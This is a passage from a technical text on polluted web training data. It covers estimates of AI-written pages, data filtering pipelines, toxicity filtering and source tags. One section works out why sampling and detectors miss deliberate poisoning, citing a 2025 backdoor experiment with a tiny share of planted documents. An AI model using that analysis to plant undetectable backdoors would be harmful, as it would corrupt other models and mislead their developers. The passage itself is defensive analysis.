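A high agreement rate between two detectors overstates how well one confirms the other's flags. Pew Research Center also ran 62,370 pages through Pangram 3.3, and the two detectors agreed on 96% of them. Because most pages are human-written, two detectors that flagged pages independently would agree about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.61. If both detectors flag the same number of pages, these figures imply that each flags only about 63% of the pages the other flags.

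Related detectors can make the same mistakes. On one benchmark of AI-written text, Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram 4, a newer commercial version, missed 36% of the texts that Open Pangram missed, but only 4% of those that Open Pangram caught. For this reason, they left Pangram 4 out of their estimate and used it only to check the other detectors' error rates.

### Why other counts are higher

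Visokay and colleagues analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. After correcting for false positives and false negatives, they estimate that 23.6% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Their estimate for English-only pages is 32.8%, more than three times the other survey's 10%, although both surveys used the same archive and main detector.

Part of the gap comes from which pages they count. They include only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, about 58% of the pages in the archive, which leaves out login screens, menus and other nearly empty pages. They calculate that without this rule the detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of English pages. That is still above 10%, but their threshold also produces more false alarms (4.5% against about 1%), which may account for some of the remaining gap.

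Their figure also depends on an assumption about false alarms. Nobody can measure these directly in recent crawls, because the crawls contain an unknown amount of AI text. If the detector flags more pages, there may be more AI text, or people may have started to write more like chatbots. The corpus alone isn't enough to tell which, just as it isn't enough to separate $q$ from $z$.

Visokay and colleagues assume that the error rates changed only once, after 2021. Every version of their model that kept this assumption and let the amount of AI text vary over time produced an estimate between 22.3% and 24.2% for August 2026. In a small trial, they let the false-alarm rate change with every crawl, and the estimate for the latest crawls ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much change they allowed.

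Other studies count only new material. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026; Imperial College London, Stanford and the Internet Archive) sampled pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. By mid-2025, about 35% of newly saved pages were AI-generated or AI-assisted. They took at most one page from each site and judged it by its longest paragraph, which had to be in English and at least 100 words long.

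Sampling one page per site gives a small business's site as much weight as a large newspaper's. This probably raises the measured rate of AI text, since Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the least-linked 90% of domains, compared with 11.6% of pages from the few hundred most central domains.

The highest of these counts comes from Graphite, a marketing agency that helps companies attract web traffic. Its *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers 55,400 dated English pages from Common Crawl whose code marks them as articles. It excludes product pages, forums and home pages. It classifies 49.9% of the articles published in early 2026 as mostly AI-written, averaged over three detectors.

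Graphite reports average error rates of about 1.7% for false alarms and 1.1% for misses. Correcting for them lowers the share only to 49.6%. But Graphite measured the miss rate on 6,000 articles that three current models wrote from the same instructions. AI text on the web comes from many more models, and people have often edited it, so the detectors probably miss more of it. If they caught only 85% of it, the true share would be about 58%.

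Small changes in method can reverse a headline when the AI-written share is near one half. TechRadar's *The internet is now mostly written by machines, study finds* reported an earlier Graphite count, which used a single detector with a false-alarm rate of about 4.2%. The newer count used three detectors, which lowered the estimates by 3.3 percentage points on average, and Axios reported it under the headline *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). TechRadar's headline also referred to the whole internet, although the result was about new articles.

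A looser definition gives an even higher number. *DeGenTWeb* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools. According to the study's title, 74% of new webpages "include AI content". Judging by that wording, a page with only some AI text would count.

| Study | What it counts | What qualifies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages in a July 2026 crawl | Score of at least 0.2 on one detector | 10% |
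| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages in that crawl dated after ChatGPT's release | The same | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages with enough text, August 2026 | AI-generated or AI-edited, after correction | 23.6% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages, one per site, mid-2025 | AI-generated or AI-assisted | About 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | Mostly AI-written, averaged over three detectors | 49.9% |

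The trends differ as well. Graphite finds that the AI share of new articles has stayed near one half since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues find that the AI share of all pages has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 before that. A steady stream of new articles, half of them AI-written, would keep raising the overall share towards one half, but would not by itself speed up the rise. The rise could speed up if people published more pages overall, or used AI more on pages that are not articles.

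For training on Common Crawl, the most relevant of these figures is the share with AI text among pages that have enough text, because nearly empty pages contribute little. The share of words written by AI may be higher still, since Visokay and colleagues estimate that 30.2% of pages with 300 or more words contain AI text, compared with 15.2% of pages with fewer than 150. This comparison assumes that the detector catches AI text equally well at every length.

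### Wrong labels, machine translation and false claims

Researchers audited labelled datasets before they audited web text. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined the test sets of ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. An algorithm flagged labels that disagreed with a trained model's predictions, and people who checked them found that about half were wrong. The paper estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the ten test sets, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

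These are lower bounds, because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm didn't flag. Checking where errors are likely finds more of them than random sampling for the same effort, but it can't show how many remain elsewhere.

For *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) collected sentences that appear on the web in more than one language. Sentences available in many languages tended to have worse translations, which suggests that machines produced them, so the number of languages is an indirect sign of machine translation. About 57% of the collected sentences had versions in at least three languages. The collection includes only sentences that have a translation, so this does not mean that machines translated 57% of the web.

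False claims are the hardest to count because a judge has to know the truth. Dolezal and colleagues used a language model to extract up to five checkable claims, such as dates and statistics, from a page. Fifty people then searched for evidence and marked each claim as supported, refuted, disputed or impossible to settle. Months with more AI text did not have a higher share of refuted claims (correlation −0.19, p = 0.27).

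This is weak evidence that AI text is as accurate as human text. Each person checked claims from five pages, so the study covered at most 250 pages over 33 months, or seven or eight a month. A monthly error rate based on so few pages is very noisy, and the study could easily have missed a moderate increase.

An audit of this kind is also likely to miss widely shared errors, even with more checkers. Somebody who looks up the equal-transit story will find encyclopedias and textbooks that support it, and may mark it as true. Widely shared errors are the ones that most favour the instrumental model.

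A developer who is worried about one subject should sample pages on that subject. If one page in a million explains lift, a random sample of 10,000 pages will probably contain none. But the developer can search the corpus for pages on lift, draw 100 of them and ask an aerodynamics expert to read them to get a rough estimate of the topic's pollution rate.

### What a random sample misses

Suppose a developer reads 10,000 random documents and finds no poison. If a share $p$ of the corpus is poisoned, the chance of drawing $n$ clean documents in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

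$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 10,000 documents, the bound is 0.03%. In a corpus of a billion documents, that still leaves room for 300,000 poisoned ones.

An attacker may need far fewer. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the planted documents that created a backdoor made up as little as 0.00016% of the training data. If we treat this as a share of documents, a sample of 10,000 has a 1.6% chance of including even one of them. To have a 95% chance, the developer needs

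$$n \approx \frac{3}{0.0000016} \approx 1.9 \text{ million documents.}$$

Nobody can read a sample of about 1.9 million documents, and a detector doesn't solve the problem. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would flag about 19,000 clean documents, along with about three poisoned ones if it caught them all. Reviewers would then have to recognise the poisoned documents, which may look like ordinary bad pages to anyone who doesn't know the trigger.

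When developers know what to look for, such as the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", they can count every occurrence in the whole corpus instead of sampling it. They can't search for a trigger they don't know, but they may have some idea of where an attacker would plant pages. Suppose all the poison is on recently created sites that make up 1% of the corpus. The poisoning rate on those sites is then 0.016%, and a random sample of about 19,000 of their documents has a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned document. If the attacker used older sites, the same sample would contain no poison.

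## Filtering documents before training

The simplest way to correct polluted data is to remove the bad documents. Developers of most large language models filter their web text, and public pipelines discard the great majority of it. In the mixture formula, a filter lowers ε by removing a larger share of $z$ than of $q$, which is only possible if documents from the two sources look different.

### From web page to training document

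One public pipeline comes from *DataComp-LM* (2024), a benchmark for comparing ways of selecting training data, usually shortened to DCLM. It starts from a pool of Common Crawl pages from before 2023, about 240 trillion tokens, and has four main steps:

1. Extract the text. A program strips the HTML code from each page, along with some of the menus and notices that repeat across a site.
2. Apply simple rules. These drop pages that are not in English, pages that repeat the same lines or phrases too often, and pages without ordinary English words such as "the" and "of".
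3. Remove duplicates.
4. Score the remaining documents with a quality classifier and keep the best.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) ran this code on a random sample of about 670 million tokens from the pool and recorded how much text each filter left.

| Filter | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| At least two common English words | 50.4% |
| Repetition rule | 45.3% |
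| English only | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb, a set of rules that includes these three | 13% |
| RefinedWeb, then removal of duplicates and the quality classifier | 2.1% |

If the three separate rules removed pages independently of one another, applying all of them would leave about 6% of the text. RefinedWeb applies further rules and still leaves twice that, so many pages must fail several rules at once. A page in Turkish, for example, fails both the language rule and the common-word rule.

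Each step can change the pollution rate for reasons that have little to do with quality. Extraction can create errors, much as scanning software created "vegetative electron microscopy" by joining two columns. Removing duplicates can change how often each claim appears. If 50 of the 70 equal-transit pages in the invented corpus are copies of one article, and the 30 correct pages are all different, then removing duplicates leaves 21 wrong pages and 30 correct ones. The wrong share falls from 70% to 41%, although nobody has checked which pages are correct. If 70 people each wrote the story in their own words, removing duplicates would leave the wrong share at 70%.

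### The choice of good examples

The quality classifier needs examples of good text, which someone has to choose. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. Developers take equal numbers of documents from a small reference set and from the crawl, turn each document into a list of numbers, and train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier then scores every document in the crawl between 0 and 1, and the developers keep the highest-scoring share.

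Developers have chosen very different reference sets. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) lists Wikipedia, books and a web collection as GPT-3's reference set, and pages cited by Wikipedia as LLaMA's. DCLM used OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, together with top-rated answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that DCLM's examples are mostly in the form of instructions or questions and answers, and little like an encyclopedia or a book.

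The developer's choice of reference set is a prior, because nothing in the crawl can show which set is right. A developer who chooses Wikipedia assumes that the intended model learns best from text like Wikipedia, while one who chooses Reddit answers makes a different assumption that may also be sensible.

They are also assumptions about style more than about truth. DCLM's classifier works from single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Adding the pairs raised the benchmark's main score from 40.0 to 41.0 at the 7-billion-parameter scale, so phrasing helps a little. But counting words and pairs can't establish whether a claim is true. A friendly answer that repeats the equal-transit story, the false claim that air parted by a wing must meet again behind it, will probably score well. The reference set may even contain that answer, since forum users vote for explanations they find convincing.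 *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) is about this kind of confusion between content and style.

The score also has a less obvious property. If the classifier is as accurate as possible, a document's score is

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{crawl}}(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ and $p_{\text{crawl}}$ are the probabilities of such a document in the reference set and in the crawl. The score therefore depends on the ratio of the two. Take one type of document that makes up 4 in a million of the reference set and 2 in a million of the crawl, and a rarer type with 1 in a million and 0.1 in a million. The common type scores 0.67 and the rare type scores 0.91, although the reference set contains four times as much of the common type.

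As Nait Saada and colleagues filtered more strictly, their models' predictions of the reference text first improved and then got worse for most reference sets, while accuracy on ARC-Easy, a school science test, mostly kept rising. When they split one reference set into ten parts by score, strict filtering improved predictions of the highest-scoring part and worsened predictions of the lowest. The classifier gives higher scores to reference documents that are less like the crawl. They think this is why it works, since reference documents that resemble the crawl are more likely to be poor.

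### What gets through

The effect of any filter on the pollution rate follows from its catch rate $s$ and its false-alarm rate $a$, which here are the shares of polluted and clean documents that it removes. If the original rate is ε, the new rate is

$$\epsilon' = \frac{(1-s)\,\epsilon}{(1-s)\,\epsilon + (1-a)(1-\epsilon)}.$$

If 100 of 1,000 documents are bad, a filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly removes 5% of the 900 good ones leaves 10 bad documents and 855 good ones. This lowers the pollution rate from 10% to about 1.2%.

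Running the same filter again removes nothing, because all 865 documents have already passed it. A second filter with the same rates but independent mistakes would bring the rate down to about 0.12%. Real filters seldom make independent mistakes, because the documents that pass one filter look most like good text, and other filters rely on many of the same signs.

The catch rate on a particular topic can also be much lower than the average. A web filter mostly removes spam, broken text and lists of product names. Pages about lift are usually readable and well spelled whether or not they are correct. If the filter catches only 20% of the equal-transit pages and drops 5% of the correct ones, the share of wrong pages on that topic falls from 70% to 66%. The developer could truthfully report that the corpus is eight times cleaner, but the model would still learn the wrong explanation of lift.

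### The evidence that filtering helps

Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on differently filtered versions of one web corpus, each large enough that no text had to be repeated. Accuracy on ARC-Easy generally rose as they kept a smaller share of the corpus. But when the filter's reference set was mathematical web pages, very strict filtering lowered accuracy, probably because the selected text was too specialised.

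They also tested whether filtering is only a substitute for having more good text. They used a reference set of instructions and answers to select the best 20% of the crawl, which was large enough to train on directly. A model trained on this selection reached 50.1% accuracy. They then trained a new classifier with the selection as its examples of good text, and a model trained on the top 1% by that classifier's scores reached 53.8%. So the text the new classifier chose was more useful for the test than the examples used to train it.

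These results show that filtering improves benchmark scores, which is not quite the same as improving the data. Using ARC-Easy itself as the reference set gave the best ARC-Easy scores. Nait Saada and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which dataset A counts as cleaner than dataset B if a model trained on A predicts even B better than a model trained on B does. Corpora with different amounts of scrambled text mostly passed this test, but corpora that differed only in classifier scores did not. The paper concludes that such classifiers mainly make training data more similar to the evaluations.

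FineWeb, another public web corpus, provides similar but weaker evidence. In early experiments for *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that even models with 1.8 billion parameters did poorly on medical questions after training on FineWeb's default version. They switched to FineWeb-Edu, a selection of its educational pages, to get reasonable performance. This shows that selecting documents can affect performance on a subject, although educational text would be expected to help on a medical test.

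For random pollution, theory can say how much a filter saves. Pareek, Oh and Du (2025), in *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, studied models that learn from pairs of images and captions, where a share ε of the captions belong to some other image. With $n$ pairs, the error of an unfiltered model is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{(1-\epsilon)\sqrt{n}}.$$

The mismatched pairs weaken the connection between image and caption, and they do not reduce the sampling noise in it. Developers can instead train a first model on all the pairs, use it to remove pairs that seem mismatched, and train again. When most pairs are correct, the error is then at most proportional to

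$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1-\epsilon)\,n}},$$

which is what one would expect from having only the correct pairs. At ε = 0.2, the unfiltered method needs about 25% more data for the same accuracy. Both errors go to zero as $n$ grows, so for this kind of pollution a filter saves data and compute but is never strictly necessary.

### What quality and toxicity filters cost

Longpre and colleagues ran the largest early comparison of filters, training 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. They measured quality with the classifier used for Google's PaLM, and toxicity (insults, threats, profanity and similar text) with Perspective, an automatic scoring service trained on forum comments. They then fine-tuned each model and tested it on about 30 question-answering datasets.

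| Text removed from the C4 web corpus | Text kept | Average change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quality | 91% | +2.5% |
| Lower quality, strictest setting | 46% | +0.7% |
| Highest quality | 73% | −3.1% |
| Most toxic | 98% | +0.2% |
| More toxic, strictest setting | 61% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic | 92% | +1.7% |

Losing data cannot fully explain the harm from toxicity filters. A quality filter that kept 73% of the text improved the average by 1.2%, while a toxicity filter that kept 76% lowered it by 2.0%. One likely reason is that toxic text is often good in other respects. In a second corpus that Longpre and colleagues examined, books had the most profanity and sexual content of any source but also high quality scores.

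Toxicity filters made models produce less toxic text but also made them worse at recognising it, which matters to a company that wants a model to moderate comments. Quality filters, by contrast, increased toxic output. These models are small and old by 2026 standards, so the exact percentages are mainly of historical interest, but later work has found the same conflict between reducing toxic output and recognising toxic text.

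Filters also differ in whose writing they remove. The English rule in DCLM's pipeline alone discards about 72% of the tokens, including good data for a developer who wants a model that works in Turkish. The quality classifier that Longpre and colleagues used gave low scores to biomedical articles, academic papers and code, though specialists would be unlikely to consider them bad. Perspective wrongly marks some neutral text as toxic and reflects the norms of the people who labelled its training data. A classifier that uses edited prose as its examples of good text would probably also give low scores to dialects and to the writing of people who learned English late.

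A quality classifier's scores do not reliably predict which subjects a model will do worse on after filtering. Light filtering improved performance most on biomedical and academic questions, by about 6%, even though the classifier rated text from those fields among the worst. The classifier rated books among the best, but performance on questions about them fell by 2% to 7%. To find out how filtering affects each subject, the developer has to train a model and test it.

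### Keeping some toxic text

If a model will go through post-training anyway, it may be better to leave some unwanted text in. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text, adding posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language, in proportions from 0% to 25%. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity while it generates text.

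| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The toxicity scores run from 0 to 100 and are based on responses to prompts from the ToxiGen dataset. The model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model before treatment but less toxic after every treatment in the table. Strong steering damaged its general language ability more than the clean model's, so weak steering gives the fairest comparison. With weak steering, both models kept nearly the same ability, and the model trained with 4chan data was less than half as toxic as the clean one.

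Li and colleagues explain this with a smaller experiment on artificial sequences. When a type of data is rare, a model tends to represent it with directions that overlap with those for other things, so suppressing it also suppresses them. With more examples, the representation becomes more separate. Consistent with this, simple classifiers detected toxicity more accurately from the activations of models whose training data included 4chan.

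The benefit under steering peaked when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan and then shrank, and the best share for larger models could be quite different. The result also depends on steering, because anyone who uses the model without it gets the more toxic version. Developers can also keep such documents and tag them, which gives the model another way to separate them from ordinary text. This experiment is no reason to keep false pages, because a false explanation of lift looks like a true one, while 4chan posts are usually easy to recognize.

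### Filtering single tokens

Whole documents are often too large a unit to filter. A 1,000-word history of aviation may contain one 50-word paragraph that repeats the false equal-transit explanation of lift. A document filter must either keep that paragraph or discard the other 950 words, which are good, along with it.

Rathi and Radford tested a finer method, filtering individual tokens. They wanted a model without medical knowledge but with knowledge of related subjects such as biology, as a safe stand-in for removing dangerous knowledge. They trained a small classifier to judge each token in its context, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. They tried two ways of using its output. In loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but gets no training signal for predicting them. Removal withholds that signal too, and replaces each medical token in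 the text with a placeholder.

At the same loss on medical text, token filtering harmed models' learning of biology less than document filtering did. The difference grew with model size. An unfiltered model could match the medical loss of the largest token-filtered models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Matching document-filtered models of that size took about 1/30. Both kinds of filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams but did not get noticeably worse at subjects outside biology and medicine.

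Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing tokens more aggressively, but this also removes more good text and works best with large models that can learn from what is left. Token classifiers could become more accurate than the weak labels they learned from, while document classifiers did not.

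After the same training to refuse medical questions, models trained with token removal refused them about twice as often as unfiltered models, and did not refuse ordinary requests more often. This contrasts with the finding by Li and colleagues, which suggests that a model that has never seen medicine would be hard to teach these refusals. Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-removal models only had to distinguish familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. That would not work for toxicity, because toxic sentences consist largely of ordinary words. Models trained with document filtering, however, refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

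None of these experiments involved removing false claims. Medical vocabulary is fairly easy to recognise, but a wrong explanation of lift uses mostly the same words as a correct one. Token filtering would allow a bad paragraph to be removed with less loss of the good text around it, but somebody would still have to find the paragraph.

### When the unfiltered crawl wins

All filters throw away some useful text. This matters little when a developer can afford to train on only a fraction of the web, because the alternative to a discarded page is a better page. It matters more when compute is plentiful and text is scarce. Mohri and colleagues asked which dataset would be best if compute were no limit at all. For a dataset $D$, they looked for

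$$\mathcal{L}^{\star}(D) = \min_{M,N}\ \text{loss of a model with } M \text{ parameters after } N \text{ training steps on } D.$$

They approximated this with the 670-million-token pool and its five filtered versions. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, making up to hundreds of passes over the smaller datasets, and adjusted a penalty that limits memorisation. They mainly measured average loss on three collections of text: English pages from C4, educational pages from FineWeb-Edu and a set of synthetic texts. Because these collections are fairly clean, the measure should, if anything, favour filtered data.

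The smallest models did worse on the unfiltered pool than on most filtered versions, and longer training seemed unable to change this. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered pool overtook all five filtered versions after enough training steps, and this happened earlier for larger models. As total compute rose, the pool went from the worst of the six datasets to the best. Results on three question-answering benchmarks were noisier but showed roughly the same pattern.

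The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, which is very little for a model with a billion parameters, so Mohri and colleagues gave that filter 100 million tokens, more than the RefinedWeb version had. The pool and the more loosely filtered versions still performed better.

They next added text that was much worse than anything a filter would normally have to deal with:

- Random strings. They made up 10,000 "words" of three to eight random letters and joined them into documents.
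- Shuffled words. They took extra web pages and put the words of each in random order.

Adding either shuffled pages or random strings to the pool made small models worse, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. At 330 million parameters, models trained on the pool plus shuffled pages overtook models trained on the pool alone after about 11 billion training tokens, roughly 16 passes over the original pool. This held for every amount of shuffled text except the largest, eight times the size of the pool, where the models had not caught up when the runs ended. A shuffled page about France still contains "France" and "Paris" close together, so a large model can learn something from it. Random strings contain nothing to learn, and models trained with them mostly just approached the performance of models trained on the pool alone.

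Shuffled text in the training data made the model's predictions worse for the first few tokens of a document, because there was no earlier text to indicate whether the document was shuffled. The harm disappears after a few words, which are enough to distinguish shuffled text from normal text.

### How much compute this would take

The 670-million-token pool is tiny compared with the web, and larger pools need more training before filtering stops helping. For a billion-parameter model, the unfiltered text overtook the RefinedWeb version after about one pass over the 670-million-token pool, three passes over a 2-billion-token pool and ten passes over a 10-billion-token pool. Larger models needed fewer passes, and for an 80-million-parameter model the unfiltered text never overtook the RefinedWeb version on the 10-billion-token pool.

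Mohri and colleagues used these crossing points to estimate how much training compute it would take for the whole 240-trillion-token pool to beat its RefinedWeb version. One estimate assumed 600 training tokens per parameter, and the other assumed four passes over the pool. Both were about $10^{30}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training.

The estimate is about 2,000 times the compute of the largest pretraining runs they cite, which used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. They also cite a forecast of runs with $10^{29}$ FLOP by 2030, which is still ten times below the estimate. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so using the estimated compute in four passes over the pool would require a model with about 170 trillion parameters. At 600 tokens per parameter, the model would have about 17 trillion parameters and train on the pool about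 42 times. Both setups are far from anything in the experiments.

The estimate extrapolates from pools of at most 10 billion tokens to one 24,000 times larger. The fitted lines were very straight over the range that Mohri and colleagues tested, but they may not stay straight beyond it. For instance, the whole web has a higher proportion of duplicates than a small sample. The experiments also left out post-training and sparse mixture-of-experts models, and they used text from before 2023, which contains little AI writing. The figure is better evidence that filtering will remain useful for years than of when it will stop being useful.

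### Why junk is less harmful than false answers

As an exception, Mohri and colleagues expect a model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough to learn the wrong capital. Shuffled pages and random strings change which texts the model sees, whereas false pages change which answer follows a given question. A larger model only learns the false answer more precisely.

Their theory section describes the harmless case with a very simple model. There are $k$ tasks, such as predicting good text and predicting several kinds of junk, and the inputs of different tasks never overlap, so the model can always tell which task it faces. The model is a linear map of rank $r$, which means roughly that it can learn $r$ separate patterns. Its lowest possible error, beyond unavoidable noise, is

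$$\sum_{j=r+1}^{\rho} \sigma_j^2,$$

where $\sigma_1^2 \geq \sigma_2^2 \geq \dots \geq \sigma_\rho^2$ measure how much each pattern contributes to the data. For example, let one pattern of junk contribute 0.9 and one pattern of good text contribute 0.1. A model of rank 1 learns the junk and misses the good text entirely. A model of rank 2 learns both and loses nothing. This matches the experiments, in which junk hurt small models and large ones absorbed it.

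The theory depends on the inputs being separate. Someone who asks how a wing works doesn't indicate whether they want NASA's explanation or a homework site's, so a model of any size has to divide its probability between the two.

An appendix covers this case. It treats the trained model as a weighted vote, in which training examples similar to the question count for more. Let $P$ be the correct answer's share of the vote before filtering, and let ρ now stand for the share of wrong examples the filter keeps divided by the share of correct examples it keeps. Filtering then lowers the loss on that question by

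$$-\log\big(P + (1-P)\,\rho\big).$$

This is positive only if ρ is below 1, so a filter helps on a question only if it removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. For the question about lift, with $P = 0.3$ and the earlier weak filter, ρ is 0.80/0.95 ≈ 0.84 and the loss falls by only about 0.12 natural-log units. A filter that kept 80% of the wrong pages and only 50% of the correct ones, perhaps because the correct ones are more technical, would have a ρ of 1.6 and would raise the share of wrong pages from 70% to 79%.

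Mohri and colleagues argue that false content is too rare on the web to matter much. They searched the crawl for pages about exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark of school and professional subjects, and had a language model judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. The ratios were similar in college biology and medical genetics, and in world religions no page contradicted the correct answer.

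This is reassuring for ordinary facts, but exam questions with rare keywords are a favourable sample, because people seldom hold strong false beliefs about topics like medical genetics. They more often hold them about aerodynamic lift, diets and the causes of crime, and an average over many questions can hide poor results on those topics. The study also relied on a language model to match pages to a known answer, so it could not find errors in the answer key.

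### When to filter

The evidence supports filtering for training runs of the size developers can afford in 2026, but with looser filters as compute grows. A developer who expects to repeat the same text many times is probably filtering too much, since a discarded page may improve the model more than another pass over a good one.

Small trial runs can be misleading. Someone who compared datasets using Mohri and colleagues' 15-million-parameter model would have rejected the pool that later did best. Nait Saada and colleagues found small trials more reliable, but they compared degrees of scrambling and did not repeat data. It is therefore safer to run trials at several sizes and check whether the filter's advantage shrinks as the trials get larger.

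The kind of pollution matters as much as the amount of compute.

| Pollution | When filtering is worth it |
|---|---|
| Spam, broken pages and other recognisable junk | While compute is limited; large, long-trained models may not need it |
| Systematic errors | At any scale, but only with a filter that can tell wrong pages from right ones |
| Skewed coverage | Seldom, since filters often remove more of what is already scarce |
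| AI-written text | Uncertain, because the experiments on unfiltered data used older crawls |
| Toxic text | Partly, if the developers will also train or steer the model against toxicity |
| Deliberate poison | At any scale, though an attacker can write pages that pass a quality classifier |

A developer who cares about lift would get little from a stricter quality threshold. Having the aerodynamics expert read all the pages on lift instead of a sample, and remove the wrong ones, would be more useful. This would take the expert a few days and remove almost no text. The expert can do this for a few hundred subjects at most, so the developer has to decide which errors matter before looking for them.

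## Marking documents by source or quality

Developers can label doubtful documents instead of deleting them. They put a conditioning tag at the start of each document, such as the website's address or a word for the document's quality, and train the model as usual. When somebody uses the model, the developers put the tag for good sources before the question. This tag indicates what sort of page should follow, which the question alone does not.

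A model trained this way learns a separate distribution for each tag. Without a tag, its predictions should be the average of these distributions, weighted by how common each tag is:

$$p(\text{text}) = \sum_{\text{tag}} p(\text{tag})\; p(\text{text} \mid \text{tag}).$$

Suppose, for illustration, that reliable sources write 20% of the pages about some fact and state it correctly 95% of the time, while the other sources do so 40% of the time. The probability that the model states the fact correctly is then

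- 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 51% without a tag
- 95% with the tag for reliable sources
- 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.40 ≈ 81% with that tag, if a quarter of the pages that carry it really come from the other sources.

A filter that kept only the reliable pages would also reach 95%, but it would discard four-fifths of the text. A tagged model can still learn vocabulary, grammar and other facts from the unreliable pages. Developers can also choose a different tag after training, but they would have to train again to undo a filter.

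### What one token does for stored facts

The clearest evidence on how tags help comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained models similar to GPT-2 on short biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, a university, an employer and a few other details. They had generated these facts at random, so they could calculate how many bits of knowledge a model had stored. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter after training on each person's facts 1,000 times, and about 1 bit after 100 times.

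They then made seven-eighths of the training tokens junk biographies, drawn from a pool of 100 million other people. The pool was so large that a model saw most of these people no more than once and learned almost nothing about them. In some runs, they also put one special token at the start of every useful biography.

| Times the model saw each useful fact | Reduction in stored knowledge, no token | Reduction with the token |
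|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20-fold | 2-fold |
| 300 | 3-fold | None |
| 600 | 1.5-fold | Not tested |
| 1,000 | 1.3-fold | Not tested |

All of these figures use the same baseline, a model that saw each fact 100 times without any junk, so they understate the harm in the lower rows. A model that sees each fact 1,000 times without junk stores about twice as much as the baseline. Compared with that model, the reduction in the last row is about 2.6-fold.

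Nothing in the training data explained what the token meant. But the facts that followed it recurred, unlike those in the other biographies, which probably made them worthwhile for the model to store. Allen-Zhu and Li expect an address such as wikipedia.org to work the same way. They also found that junk did no harm when it kept repeating facts about the same 1,000 people.

The junk in this experiment competed with the useful facts but was not false and never contradicted them. The experiment therefore shows that a tag can help a model store more, but not that it makes the model more truthful. The equal-transit story is also repeated often, so a model could learn to favour a site that repeats it just as easily as one that corrects it.

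### From control codes to web addresses

Developers first used tags to control the topic and style of a model's output. CTRL, a 2019 language model, learned from documents that began with "control codes", such as the name of their source, and users could steer its output by choosing a code.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used the same idea to stop models from copying unwanted text. They used a classifier to score every sentence in the training data for toxicity, then added a "good" or "bad" token to each one depending on its score. The models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. Text they generated after the good token had an average toxicity score of 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0141 for text from an ordinary model. Tagging single sentences worked much better than tagging whole documents.

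They ran similar experiments on personal information and on badly formatted Python code, and compared tagging with filtering in all three. Filtering was the best or second-best method for reducing the unwanted text each time. On personal information and code, however, it also moved the models' output furthest from that of a much larger model, which they took as a sign of lost ability. But in a more direct test of coding, filtered models solved more programming problems than tagged ones.

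Using the tags from the start also helped. In the experiment on personal information, the score for unwanted text was 0.0013 with tags throughout training and 0.0018 with tags only in the second half.

One weakness is that the classifier that tagged the training sentences also graded the output. The results show that the models learned what this classifier counts as toxic. If the classifier wrongly marks some harmless sentences as toxic, a model that learned to avoid such sentences would score better.

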